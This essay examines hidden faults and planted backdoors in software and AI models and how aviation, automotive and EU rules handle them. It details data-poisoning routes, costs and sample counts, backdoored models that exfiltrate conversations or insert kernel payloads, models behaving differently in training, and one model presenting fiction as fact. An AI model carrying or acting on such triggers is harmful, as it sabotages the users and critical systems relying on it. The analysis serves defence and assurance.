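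The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up less than a minute after lift-off in 1996. Its guidance software, reused from Ariane 4, failed because the new rocket's faster trajectory made a number related to sideways speed too large for the space set aside for it. The backup unit ran the same software and had failed in the same way a moment earlier.

In 2015, the FAA warned that a Boeing 787 could lose all its alternating-current power, even in flight, if its generator control units stayed on for 248 days. A counter in each unit would then overflow, and all four units would shut down together. The figure matches a counter that tracks hundredths of a second and overflows at 2^31, after 248.6 days.

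In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described a sabotaged compiler. A compiler is a program that translates source code into machine instructions. When the sabotaged one translated the login program, it added a secret password, and when it translated a new copy of the compiler, it added the sabotage again. The attacker's password could therefore work even when the source code of both programs was clean.

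In 2024, a contributor put a backdoor into xz, a compression tool that many Linux systems use, after spending more than two years earning trust on the small project that develops it. The trigger was a remote login attempt that carried data signed with the attacker's secret key. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor after noticing that logins took about half a second longer than usual.

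Tests with full coverage of the source code could still have missed all of these faults. The faulty lines in the Therac-25, the Ariane 5 and the 787 ran routinely and went wrong only with a certain timing or value. Thompson's backdoor was not in the source code, and the xz attacker hid most of the harmful code in files that looked like test data.

DO-178C includes a check on compilers. Pothon explains that developers of level A software have to find and verify any instructions that the compiler or a similar tool added. But supporting guidance suggests comparing only representative pieces of source code with the compiler's output. Thompson's compiler would pass this check because it translated every program correctly except two particular ones.

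The xz backdoor has the same structure as the first construction by Goldwasser and colleagues, in which any input with a valid signature triggers the hidden behavior. Someone who could only send login requests had no feasible way to find the xz backdoor, so ordinary software can also contain triggers that testing can't reach. But unlike someone inspecting an AI model, Freund could take the program apart once he was suspicious and find the instructions responsible.

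Ariane 5 complicates the premise in another way, because its engineers had foreseen the failure mode. They had identified seven conversions that could overflow and left three unprotected, including the one that failed. They judged that those three values could never get large enough to overflow, which was true on Ariane 4, and nobody tested the unit with the new rocket's trajectory. Engineers can therefore identify a failure mode and still not prevent it if they rule it out using an assumption that no longer holds.

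### Whether AI differs in kind

People who work with these systems disagree about how relevant this history is to AI. Some think a trained network is fundamentally different from a program because nobody can read its design. Systems engineers usually ask what a part is for and what happens if it fails, but these questions have no answer for a weight. In their view, calling a network "software" encourages engineers to trust methods that don't apply to it.

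Others reply that nobody fully understands a large conventional system either. Specialists can spend weeks isolating a single bug, and some rare faults are never explained. Engineers cope by measuring how often the system fails, splitting it into parts they can test separately, and adding simple software that takes over when something looks wrong. They could do the same when one of the parts is a network. Early electronics were also unreliable until engineers learned to build them well, so today's difficulties with networks may be temporary.

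DO-178C gives this reply some support. It accepts *product service history*, a record of earlier use, as an alternative way to show that software is fit for purpose. Pothon notes that the standard doesn't specify how many hours of use the record must cover, but that it calls for a longer record when a developer wants to replace more of the other evidence.

But to rely on that record, the developer has to know which version was running, show that the old use resembles the new one, and account for any code that was inactive during the period. The developer of an ordinary program can list the inactive code. Inactive neurons in a network could be listed too, but the published tests give no reason to think that the neurons behind a hidden response would be among them.

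A clean record is also weak evidence that either kind of system has no deliberate trigger. The backdoored versions of xz had no history of breaches before Freund investigated. Hayhurst and colleagues are sceptical of judging software by statistics at all, since the methods that work for physical devices don't apply to software.

The second position describes ordinary large software well, and it is probably right that networks and conventional software need some of the same precautions. It describes the most critical programs less well, because their developers keep them simple enough for reviewers to connect each line with a requirement, and a network lacks that connection. How much a network differs from conventional software in practice therefore depends on which conventional system it is compared with.

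Language models still differ from faulty software in three practical ways, the most obvious of which is diagnosis. Within weeks of the Ariane 5 failure, investigators had identified the conversion that overflowed. Murray and colleagues also traced several odd behaviors of a language model to particular training examples, but they had all the training data and could retrain the model to check.

The effect of a repair is also easier to predict in conventional software than in a trained model. An engineer who enlarges a counter can calculate how long it will take to overflow and show that this exceeds the life of the aircraft. When a developer retrains a model to remove a response, the response may vanish, weaken, or return after further training, and nobody can yet calculate which will happen.

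For hidden faults, the most important difference between conventional software and a neural network is that engineers can search the software for every fault of a given kind. After the 787 warning, they could list each counter in a program and work out when it would overflow. DO-178C has a supplement on formal methods, which can prove that a property holds for every possible input. Such a search covers only the kinds of fault that somebody has thought of, and it would not have exposed the backdoor in Thompson's compiler unless the engineers had also examined the machine code. An auditor can list all the neurons and weights in a large network, but doesn't know what property would identify the harmful ones.

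Regulators approved the Boeing 787 without a complete list of its failure modes, so the premise that critical systems must have foreseeable failure modes is too strong if it requires such a list. But regulators expect developers of the most critical software to account for every instruction in it and to remove any they can't account for. An AI developer can do this for the code that runs a neural network but not for the network's weights.

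## Whether AI systems meet the standards for critical systems

Engineers can't trace a network's weights to requirements, so standards bodies are writing separate rules for learned systems. These rules help only if they cover the kind of system in question, address hidden responses, and someone can show that the system complies. Aviation is closest to meeting these conditions, but only for small models that do modest jobs.

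### The planned aviation standard

SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, are preparing ARP6983/ED-324. It would do for machine learning roughly what DO-178C does for ordinary aircraft software. The August 2025 draft covered only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It also went no higher than level C, the middle assurance level, so a developer could not use it for a function whose failure might be hazardous or catastrophic.

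The draft excluded information security, including deliberate data poisoning. It would help a careful developer avoid mistakes but not stop someone from tampering with the data. In July 2025 the committee agreed to form a separate security group, which planned to start by looking for gaps.

The committee missed its June 2026 target for publishing the standard. That month, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed ED-324 among almost 150 standards in development. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's web page, lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026, so its scope is not yet final. The first SAE ballot produced about 1,800 comments, which may help explain the delay.

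The page also lists a report on information-security concerns, due on the same day. Requirements may not follow quickly. The committee published its concerns about machine learning in general in 2021, and the standard meant to address them is still unfinished.

ED-324 avoids the traceability problem by having engineers write requirements for a model and its input and output processing as a whole, instead of for individual weights. The committee describes a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. A backdoored model would be incorrect in this sense, but it could pass every required test.

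### What learning assurance asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing its own rules based on *learning assurance*, which is evidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model works well enough on inputs that were not in its training data.

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for aerospace manufacturers, describes what developers have to do to certify a model for aircraft. They have to define the *operational design domain*, which is the range of conditions the model should handle, and show that their data cover it. They also have to check that the labels are correct and record how each version of the model was produced from the raw data. Finally, they have to show that the model behaves the same on the aircraft's computer as it did after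 training. This comparison would not reveal a hidden response to a trigger, because a faithful copy of the model would preserve it.

The data checks would catch some poisoning. In the basic attack on classifiers, every poisoned example has a wrong label, so a reviewer who checked all the labels could find them all. Checking a sample is less reliable. If 100 of 100,000 images are poisoned and a reviewer checks 1,000 at random, the reviewer has a 63% chance of seeing at least one, and a single wrong label looks like an ordinary mistake. Label checks would also miss an accidental fault like the one in the fictional taxis that braked for printed faces, because every label in their training data could have been right.

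EASA also asks for a numerical bound on *generalisation*, the gap between a model's performance on its data and on new inputs. In a simple version, the true error rate lies, with 95% confidence, within

√(ln 40 / 2n)

of the rate measured on n independent test inputs. For 10,000 tests this is about 1.4 percentage points. A trigger that occurs in one input in a million adds at most 0.0001 points to the error rate, so a backdoored model can easily satisfy the bound. The bound also assumes that new inputs come from the same source as the tests, which an attacker's inputs would not.

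Unlike the ED-324 draft, EASA's guidance addresses poisoning by name. In Issue 02 of its Concept Paper, published in March 2024, EASA asks developers to consider attacks that alter data to change a model's behaviour in a chosen direction, document a defence, and verify that it works. As an example, it suggests a technique called STRIP to check for poisoning before a model enters service.

STRIP tests one input at a time by blending it with several others and checking whether the model's answer changes. Blending usually changes the answer for an ordinary image, but a strong trigger still produces the planted answer, so STRIP can detect an image that contains the trigger. Before the model enters service, an engineer who doesn't know the trigger probably has only ordinary images to test, and a poisoned model can respond to those normally. STRIP therefore seems better suited to screening inputs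 during use.

EASA's Issue 02 acknowledges that no commonly recognised protection has proved effective in all cases, and that an AI system's defences may degrade faster than those of standard aviation technology. It therefore asks developers to design systems that fail safely if an unforeseen attack occurs. This is realistic, but it means that much of the safety must come from the system around the model rather than from the model itself.

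Issue 02 is early, non-binding guidance. In November 2025 EASA took a step towards binding rules with its proposal NPA 2025-07. EASA describes it as a response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the EU AI Act, which includes a duty to deal with data poisoning. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade-press article, EASA says the proposal addresses unintended behaviour and inputs from outside the intended domain. Developers would have to show where their data came from and that the data represent real conditions. Models could not learn in service, and any update would go through a documented change process.

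Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to the rules for each part of aviation. The regulations listed in EASA's terms of reference for this work include those on aircrew, air traffic controllers and airports.

In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper for comment. It extends the paper to reinforcement learning, systems that reason from explicit knowledge, and operations in which the human user is remote or absent. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about its opening chapters, EASA accepts that nobody can verify every behaviour of a learned system and aims to keep the uncertainty within bounds. The proposal would also allow off-the-shelf language models, as long as the function is not too critical.

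According to the post, the operational domain substitutes for traceability. Engineers who can't trace an output to a rule can still check whether the input was within the declared conditions. This helps with accidental failures in conditions the developers never planned for, but it helps less with a planted trigger, because an attacker can choose one within the domain. For example, a domain that covers daylight landings would still cover one with an unusual mark beside the runway.

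### A neural network that suggests altitudes

The FAA, the US regulator, has started with individual applications. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level, a tool that suggests the best altitude to pilots. It uses a compact neural network instead of a calculation that needs much more computing power. Because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice, the tool has to meet only level D, the lowest level at which DO-178C requires any testing.

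Collins gave the FAA test results and descriptions of the network, its operating conditions, and its training data and process. The two then agreed in writing on how such evidence could satisfy the FAA's rules, but the agreement does not approve a finished product.

This case is unusually favourable because level D software needs no low-level requirements or structural coverage. Developers can therefore provide nearly everything for the network that they would have to provide for ordinary software. Level C requires both, and nobody can supply them in a meaningful way for a network's weights.

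Engineers can also reliably recognise mistakes by comparing the network's answers with those of the calculation it replaces. If such a tool had five inputs and engineers tried 100 values of each, they would have 10 billion combinations to test, which would take under three hours at a million tests a second. A hidden response could still lie between the tested values, but mathematical proofs about small networks can sometimes rule that out.

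A network that takes images as input is much harder to test, even if it is also small and fixed. There are more than 10^1,800 possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades per pixel. EASA's Concept Paper includes a use case in which a camera system guides landings, and no calculation gives the right answer for every picture of a runway.

The FAA is concerned that ED-324 concentrates on how developers build a model rather than on the deployed model. The agency wants evidence about six characteristics of the model, including its expected error, its sensitivity to changes in the input and how completely the data cover the valid inputs. For accidental faults, this seems a useful correction, because developers can follow a careful process and still produce a bad model.

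Testers would learn little about a rare trigger from these measurements. If the altitude tool were wrong by 10,000 feet on one input in a million, its average error would rise by only a hundredth of a foot. Sensitivity would be very high close to the trigger, but testers would see this only if they happened to try inputs there.

The definitions of intended and unintended behaviour cause a further problem. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that a model's intended behaviour is defined as its output for inputs inside the operational design domain, and its unintended behaviour as its output for inputs outside it. A planted response to a valid combination of weight and temperature would therefore count as intended. Engineers who saw it would still treat it as an error, but if they followed the definitions, they would look for strange behaviour outside the domain and miss it.

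There is little evidence that any airborne system has met the new rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal European approvals by the end of 2025. In September 2026, EASA (2026) presented national aviation authorities with a paper that lists guidance, research and consultations among the agency's recent activities, but no approved system. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US report on work done between 2021 and 2024, describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

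### Cars and industrial machinery

Car makers have had their own AI safety document, ISO/PAS 8800, since December 2024. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", which ISO can publish before it has the broad agreement needed for a full standard. The document builds on two car safety standards, ISO 26262, which covers faults, and ISO 21448, which covers unsafe behaviour without a fault. Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers set safety requirements for the AI part, control the quality of its datasets, analyse how its outputs could fall short, and write an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. They keep checking that argument once the cars are on the road.

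An accidental hidden response fits this scheme as one way a model's outputs can fall short. But developers still have to discover it, and the specification can't list every such response in advance. Deliberate attacks fall mainly under the separate standard for car security. An outside assessor can confirm that a company followed ISO/PAS 8800, but a sound process can still produce a network with a trigger that nobody thought to test for.

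For industrial machinery, ISO and IEC published TR 5469 in January 2024, a technical report that offers guidance but sets no requirements. It divides AI technology into three classes. Engineers can assess the first with existing safety standards. The second needs additional methods, but engineers can identify the properties it should have and how to achieve them. No sufficient methods are known yet for the third. A network that reproduces a known calculation is probably in the second class. A general-purpose language model controlling a dangerous machine would be hard to place in any class but the third.

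ISO and IEC began the TS 22440 series to turn the guidance in TR 5469 into requirements, with further advice and worked examples in separate parts. The series was still in draft in 2025, so manufacturers could use TR 5469 to think through a design but could not claim to comply with it the way they could with IEC 61508.

### General-purpose models and the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is more explicit about poisoning than any of these industrial documents. Its Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. According to BSI, the British standards body, the planned standard supporting this requirement is meant to cover measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training data. It is also meant to cover "model poisoning", in which an attacker manipulates a pre-trained component that the developer builds on.

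Article 15 requires these measures only "where appropriate". It sets no maximum failure rate and defines no assurance levels like those in aviation, so a developer can't tell from the text how much evidence is enough.

Under Article 15 of the EU AI Act, accidental faults are a matter of robustness and attacks are a matter of cybersecurity. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that both can cause unwanted changes in a model's output, and that both can come from its training data. An engineer who finds a strange response may not know whether an accident or an attack caused it.

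The missing detail is supposed to come from CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, a draft European standard on cybersecurity for AI systems. The draft is meant to provide objective criteria for deciding whether a measure deals adequately with a vulnerability. DIN, the German standards body, has put a contents list online, apparently from the same draft, that places data poisoning first among the measures. An earlier chapter covers how to decide which risks are relevant, so how well the standard protects against poisoning will depend heavily on how developers are allowed to justify leaving it out. CEN-CENELEC lists 12 January 2027 as the publication date, and nobody can use the standard to demonstrate compliance before then.

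The National Law Review, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), reports that an amending law has postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and the operation of critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already under EU safety law, such as machinery.

Article 15 applies to high-risk systems, not to general-purpose models on their own. If a company builds a hiring tool on another company's language model, the tool must meet the article's requirements, even though its builder has probably never seen the model's training data. The builder could test the tool, scan the model if it has the weights, and ask the supplier for evidence, but it could not check billions of documents for a few hundred poisoned ones.

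The developers of the most powerful models have separate duties under Article 55, which include adversarial testing and protecting the model against attack. Adversarial testing is unlikely to find a trigger that nobody can guess. Protecting a finished model from theft or tampering does not remove a response it learned from public web text.

Security guidance also exists for AI in general. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* gives data poisoning as one reason why AI needs a separate code from other software. In December 2025, the standards body ETSI published a European standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*. Following such guidance should make a developer harder to attack, but it doesn't show that a particular model has no backdoor. An engineer would want evidence of that before giving the model a critical task.

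### What developers publish about their own models

Developers of general-purpose models publish their test results in documents called *system cards* and set their own conditions for release in safety frameworks. Much of this material concerns dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computers, and capability tests are not designed to find backdoors.

A developer can still come across a hidden response while examining a model. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes early versions that sometimes presented details from a fictional scenario as real. The company traced this to transcripts from one of its own experiments, which had ended up in the pretraining data. Nobody had planted the response, and the researchers noticed it because the outputs were odd. They would not have had this clue if the response had never appeared during testing.

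To support a claim that a model contains no planted behaviour, a developer would have to state in the system card which kinds of trigger and behaviour it looked for. It would also have to report how often the same search found backdoors in deliberately poisoned test models, and how often the search raised false alarms on clean ones. Readers could use these two rates to work out how much a negative result should reassure them.

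The best published methods would support only a limited claim, since even Microsoft's scanner works less well when the planted output varies. A large developer has some advantages over an outsider scanning its model, because it has the training data and earlier versions of the model. A smaller company that fine-tunes someone else's model may have neither.

### Whether a narrow scope is enough

EASA argued in its September 2026 paper that the evidence should be in proportion to the risk and to how much people rely on the system. If someone independently checks every output of a tool, the tool itself may not need qualification. The ED-324 committee similarly defends its level C limit as protection against the uncertainties of a new technology.

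This position makes engineering sense because an assurance level reflects the harm that a wrong output could do, whatever its cause. If a wrong output from a function would at worst give the pilots extra work, a hidden response in that function should not do much more harm than any other fault.

Statistical testing is also more feasible at the lower levels. Under certification guidance for large aircraft, a failure with major effects should occur less than about once in 100,000 flight hours. By the 3/n rule, 300,000 hours without such a failure would support this with 95% confidence, and 100 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would reach that total in one year. According to the blog post on Proposed Issue 03, the paper allows for evidence of this kind from "shadow operations", in which a system collects experience in real conditions before anyone relies on it.

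Monitoring in service is meant to catch failures that the tests missed. Under Issue 02, developers should set metrics, thresholds and evaluation periods in advance. Thresholds work well for a fault that keeps recurring, but an attacker may need the planted response only once or twice. If an alarm goes off when more than 1% of 10,000 outputs are wrong, two triggered failures add only 0.02 percentage points to the error rate. Developers should also record data for investigating incidents, which may be more useful against a backdoor because the record could contain the trigger.

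The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, takes a stricter view in the Halldale article. It wants AI to meet the same standards as any other aviation system, and does not accept less control or understanding of a system because it is called AI. It considers "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can follow how they reach their decisions.

Applied strictly, the association's position would exclude neural networks even from minor advisory tasks. That seems excessive, because DO-178C doesn't require developers of level D software to submit source code as evidence either. The association's objection is stronger at level C, where ordinary software has to meet requirements that a neural network can't, and learning assurance has to substitute for them.

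The objection would be even stronger if regulators allowed AI into more critical functions. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says in the same article that EASA expects no approvals before 2035 for systems that share decisions with people. But according to the blog post, Proposed Issue 03 would let a system with a proven net safety benefit drop one assurance level, within limits. That benefit is an average over many operations, so a rare hidden response would hardly affect it.

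The regulators' argument is weakest on deliberate attacks. A safety assessment may accept the risk of wrong altitude advice because such advice should be rare and seldom coincide with another problem. But an attacker who knows the trigger can cause the wrong advice at a bad time, such as when the crew is already busy with bad weather. An assessment that treats the two events as independent would underestimate the risk, even if it assigned the right level to wrong advice on its own.

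## Who could plant a hidden response, and what follows when many copies share it

An attacker who knows a trigger can choose when to use it, but first somebody has to plant the hidden response in a model used for important work. That person might be a stranger who writes on the public web, a contractor who supplies training examples, an employee of the developer, or someone who distributes modified copies of a model.

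### Text on the public web

Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already change the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider could do so.

Many large image collections are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of the domains have expired, so anyone can buy them and put up different images. An attacker could have controlled about 40,000 images, or 0.01% of the LAION-400M collection, for $60 a year. Carlini and colleagues bought a few such domains, served no images from them, and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 of the roughly 400 million images on their own computers. The model trained on these images gave a chosen picture the wrong label 60% of the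 time.

The second way is to edit Wikipedia pages just before they are copied for training. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots, which keep whatever a page contained when the copying program reached it. The copying followed a predictable schedule, so an attacker could time edits to be included. Carlini and colleagues estimated that such edits could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles, though they expected limits on rapid editing and bans on abusive users to keep the real figure lower. Holding each snapshot back for a day to include later corrections would catch about 90% of malicious edits.

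The rest of the web has no editors who check every page. Graf and colleagues estimated how often a comment posted under a web article would end up in training data. About 3.4% of the pages they sampled had comments, text extraction preserved 71.9% of those comments, and 5.5% of the extracted pages passed the quality filters. Multiplying these gives an estimate of 0.13%. At that rate, an attacker would have to post on about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the data, and automated tools could do this.

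That estimate may be too low, because it treats a comment of about 38 words as equal to one of Souly and colleagues' documents, which averaged nearly 1,700 tokens. If the amount of text matters as much as the number of documents, the attacker would need several million attempts. Graf and colleagues also found that adverts don't work, because the text that crawlers extract doesn't include them. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. Rewriting removed the kind of gibberish Souly and colleagues planted, but about two-thirds of false claims written in natural language survived.

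A stranger on the web also has to choose the poisoned text before the developer inspects the data and the finished model, as Souly and colleagues point out. The attacker can't see the other training data or correct a failed attempt. Once the model is public, though, they can type the trigger and find out whether it works.

### Contractors and employees

A contractor who writes fine-tuning examples needs much less text to plant a trigger. Wen and colleagues planted their length trigger with ninety examples, few enough to go unnoticed in a contractor's delivery or a crowdsourced dataset, according to Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026). The backdoor still worked about 40% of the time after substantial retraining on an unrelated task. In another test, the model tried to email the conversation to an outsider in 75% of trials once the conversation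 had passed 700 tokens. The researchers called this test a proof of concept because the result depends on the model and on how it calls other software.

The contractor does not control the rest of the training data, and clean examples that happen to meet the trigger condition can weaken the response. A reviewer can also read ninety examples in an afternoon, although that would not expose a problem in data that looks as innocent as the old bird names. If someone later finds the backdoor, a developer with good records can trace the examples to the contractor.

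Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that attackers could also hijack coding agents through poisoned checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model. An employee who can edit a checkpoint doesn't need to change the training data, as the Lazarus edits showed. An outsider could do the same through a stolen account or a compromised storage system, so Microsoft considers models that a company builds for itself vulnerable too, Help Net Security reports.

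Access controls and a protected copy of the original weights make this harder, but less so for an employee who administers them. Carlini and colleagues' defences also depend on the honesty of the people who maintain and distribute the data. The xz backdoor showed that an attacker may spend years earning the trust given to such people.

### Modified copies of open models

Anyone can download an open model, change it and publish the result. In July 2026, Digital Trends described an experiment by Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University. After training on ten poisoned examples, a model reliably wrote code that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100. Larger models were easier to compromise.

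The article, which draws on a report in The Register, mentions no trigger. If the model wrote vulnerable code for every request, a routine security review would soon have exposed it. Ten examples may be enough to change a model's general habits but too few to hide the change, so the figure doesn't contradict *SilentCall*, where no backdoor became reliable with fewer than 750 examples.

AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes a clearly hidden response. The researcher fine-tuned five open models of different designs to insert a potentially malicious payload whenever a user asked them to change a file in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The payload appeared in every such change, and the models behaved normally on all the other tasks tested. If one developer using such a model missed the payload and the kernel's reviewers did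 too, it could reach many people who had never heard of the model.

The distributor's main difficulty is getting people to use the copy. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that nobody is likely to put a cheaply fine-tuned backdoored model into production. That is plausible for a large company that downloads models from their original developers, but less so for individuals and small firms. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, reports that more than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, meaning that somebody has removed their tendency to refuse requests. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some have had millions of downloads. Comparing such a model's weights with the original's will always show a difference, even without a backdoor, because the advertised change alters them.

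### What people have found outside research

Carlini and colleagues checked whether anyone had used the expired-domain attack by looking for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. In a collection of 3.3 million images, they found one, whose new owner was showing advertisements. They found nothing malicious among the domains they checked in LAION-400M. Their search covered image collections up to August 2022, so it can't rule out attacks on text or in later years. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus either.

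Criminals use model-sharing sites, but the documented cases rely on ordinary malware. In May 2026, a fake copy of an OpenAI model reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours (The Hacker News, *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face*, 2026). The attackers probably inflated the download count. A program supplied with the model stole passwords and other data, but only if users ran it.

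*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face found five malicious models, with 2,428 downloads between them. In the main campaign, the attackers hid a remote-control program at the end of the model file. They later altered the chat template, which formats each prompt, so that the model would print the command to unpack the program. To the user this resembles a backdoor, but the attackers didn't need to train anything.

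These cases suggest that attackers currently have easier methods than poisoning a model. They are only weak evidence that nobody has planted a hidden response in a model's weights, because scanning files and templates for malware would not detect it. The lack of known incidents is better evidence that nobody has used such a response on a large scale, since doing so would probably leave traces that somebody would investigate.

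### One fault in many copies

Suppose 10,000 offices use the same model, and each office has a serious error on one working day in 1,000. If the errors are independent, about ten offices have one on a typical day, and a day with fifty almost never happens. Now suppose the model makes no ordinary errors, but a trigger reaches every copy on one day in 1,000. The long-run average is still ten errors a day, but all 10,000 offices have their errors on the same day, so no office can take over another's work.

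Duplicated safety channels have the same weakness. Suppose that two channels each fail once in 1,000 demands, and let β be the share of each channel's failures that come from a common cause. The chance that both fail on the same demand is approximately

β × 0.001 + ((1 − β) × 0.001)²

| Relation between the channels | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|
| Independent failures (β = 0) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
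| A tenth of failures share a cause (β = 0.1) | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Same model, and a reliable trigger arrives | Certain |

In the middle case, almost all the risk comes from the shared tenth. A third channel vulnerable to the same cause would barely help, because that cause would disable it too. The last row applies only to demands that contain the trigger.

Channels can fail from the same cause even if they share no parts. In Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing them. The programs had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor, and 23 of them gave correct results on more than 99.9% of a million tests.

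Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently. On two of those tests, eight programs failed at once. Some students made the same geometry mistake, forgetting that three points lie on a line when the angle at one of them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Students at both universities made the same mistakes, so separating the teams did not prevent them.

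Knight and Leveson tested only one problem, with programs of at most about 1,000 lines, and warned that the result might not hold elsewhere. They concluded only that a system combining separate versions may be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently, not that separate versions are useless. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

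Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) observes that language models have revived interest in writing several versions of a program, because they make each version cheap. If one model writes all the versions, a hidden response in that model could put the same flaw in each of them. Seemingly unrelated products can also share a fault through their base model. If two suppliers adapted their image classifiers from the same BadBone model, a company that bought both might wrongly think it had two independent checks.

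*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) applies the same reasoning to techniques for making AI safe. Ten techniques that each fail one time in ten will all fail together once in 10 billion cases if their failures are independent, but once in ten if their failures always coincide. Dung and Mai assessed seven techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. They judged that the same five conditions might defeat three of the techniques: training on human ratings, training on ratings from another AI, and having a weaker model supervise a stronger one.

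One shared weakness is emergent misalignment. Another is that a model may behave well in training and differently elsewhere, which Dung and Mai consider a problem for six of the seven techniques. They call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on their judgement rather than measured failure rates. Their table and text also disagree in places, for example on whether one technique is vulnerable to deceptive models. The comparison is a good reason to measure how often safety techniques fail together, but it can't provide a value for β.

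### Designs that limit the damage

Engineers can also design a system so that an unforeseen failure of the model does limited harm. The strongest protection is a simple backup that engineers can verify and that doesn't use the model. Knight and Leveson describe two systems that compare the outputs of separately written programs and switch to a safe state if the outputs differ. On the Airbus A310, the computers for the wing's slats and flaps disconnect, and the crew can still land, while on railways around Gothenburg, the signals turn red.

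Such a design needs a safe state to fall back on, and it may let an attacker cause a shutdown at will. On a railway, for example, an attacker might stop the trains by forcing the signals to red. If both programs contain the same backdoor, they may agree on the wrong answer, and comparing them would then miss the error.

Operators can also restrict what the model can do. For AI agents, Microsoft recommends granting only the permissions a task requires, running generated code in an isolated environment, limiting network connections, and asking a person to approve high-impact actions. These restrictions would stop many attempts to download a program or send out data. They would be less effective against the models that sabotaged Linux kernel files, because the harmful output is the work the user asked for. The person approving it would have to notice the payload in a change that otherwise looks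 right.

Running different models in parallel helps if their faults differ. Even in Knight and Leveson's experiment, two or more of the 27 programs failed together on only about 0.13% of tests, so a majority vote would have corrected most individual errors. But models from different developers may learn from the same web pages. Graf and colleagues note that one public archive, Common Crawl, supplies 97% of the documents available for one open training collection and all the documents in two others, so poison in that archive could reach all three. Comparing answers is also difficult when the task is open-ended, because two sound models will usually write different code for the same request.

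Records of where data and weights came from address the problem earlier. A developer can publish a *cryptographic hash* of each file, a short code that changes if the file changes, and users can discard any file that doesn't match. At least six of the image collections that Carlini and colleagues studied now provide hashes. In an older collection of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. A user who discarded every mismatch would lose most of the collection, even though many of those images had probably undergone only harmless changes such as resizing.

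A matching hash also shows only that a file hasn't changed since its hash was recorded. If the file was already poisoned by then, the hash will still match. The records may be more useful after an incident, because operators can use them to find every other model trained on the same data and take those models out of service together.

### The case for a catastrophe and the case against

The argument that hidden responses threaten catastrophe begins with many organizations sharing the same models. Suppose power companies, hospitals and armed forces come to rely on agents built from a few base models, and one of those models has a backdoor. An adversary could wait until a war or a crisis to use it. They might not have to contact each copy, because a change of date can activate a backdoor, as in one of Microsoft's Lazarus examples. Every agent that checks the date could then fail on the same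 day. Backup systems running the same model would fail too, and the tools engineers use for repairs might also depend on it.

Each step is possible in principle, and experiments support some of them individually, but nobody has shown the whole sequence in a large, finished assistant.

Sceptics can reply that few targets are worth the effort. The attacker has to predict which model an important organisation will choose, plant a hidden response that survives the model's training, and hope that the organisation lets the model act without an effective check. Organisations also use different versions and update them at different times. Operators could undo most of the damage by restoring files and returning to an older system. The first large attack would give investigators examples of the trigger, so the attacker might get only one good opportunity.

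Sceptics also point to staged deployment, in which an operator gives a new model to a few users, watches for problems and then expands its use. This works well for faults that appear without a trigger, but it gives little protection against an attacker who waits until the last stage, or against a response set to start on a later date. Keeping an older, unrelated system ready to take over would protect an operator better, though it costs more.

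Whether the argument from recovery holds depends on what the model controls. A company can reverse a bad change to its accounts, but not the release of its customers' medical records, and an army can't undo a missile strike. The sceptics' best point at present is probably that there are few targets, but that point could weaken as organisations give models more authority. The same backdoor could do far more harm in a model that an army lets fire weapons than in one it uses to summarise reports.
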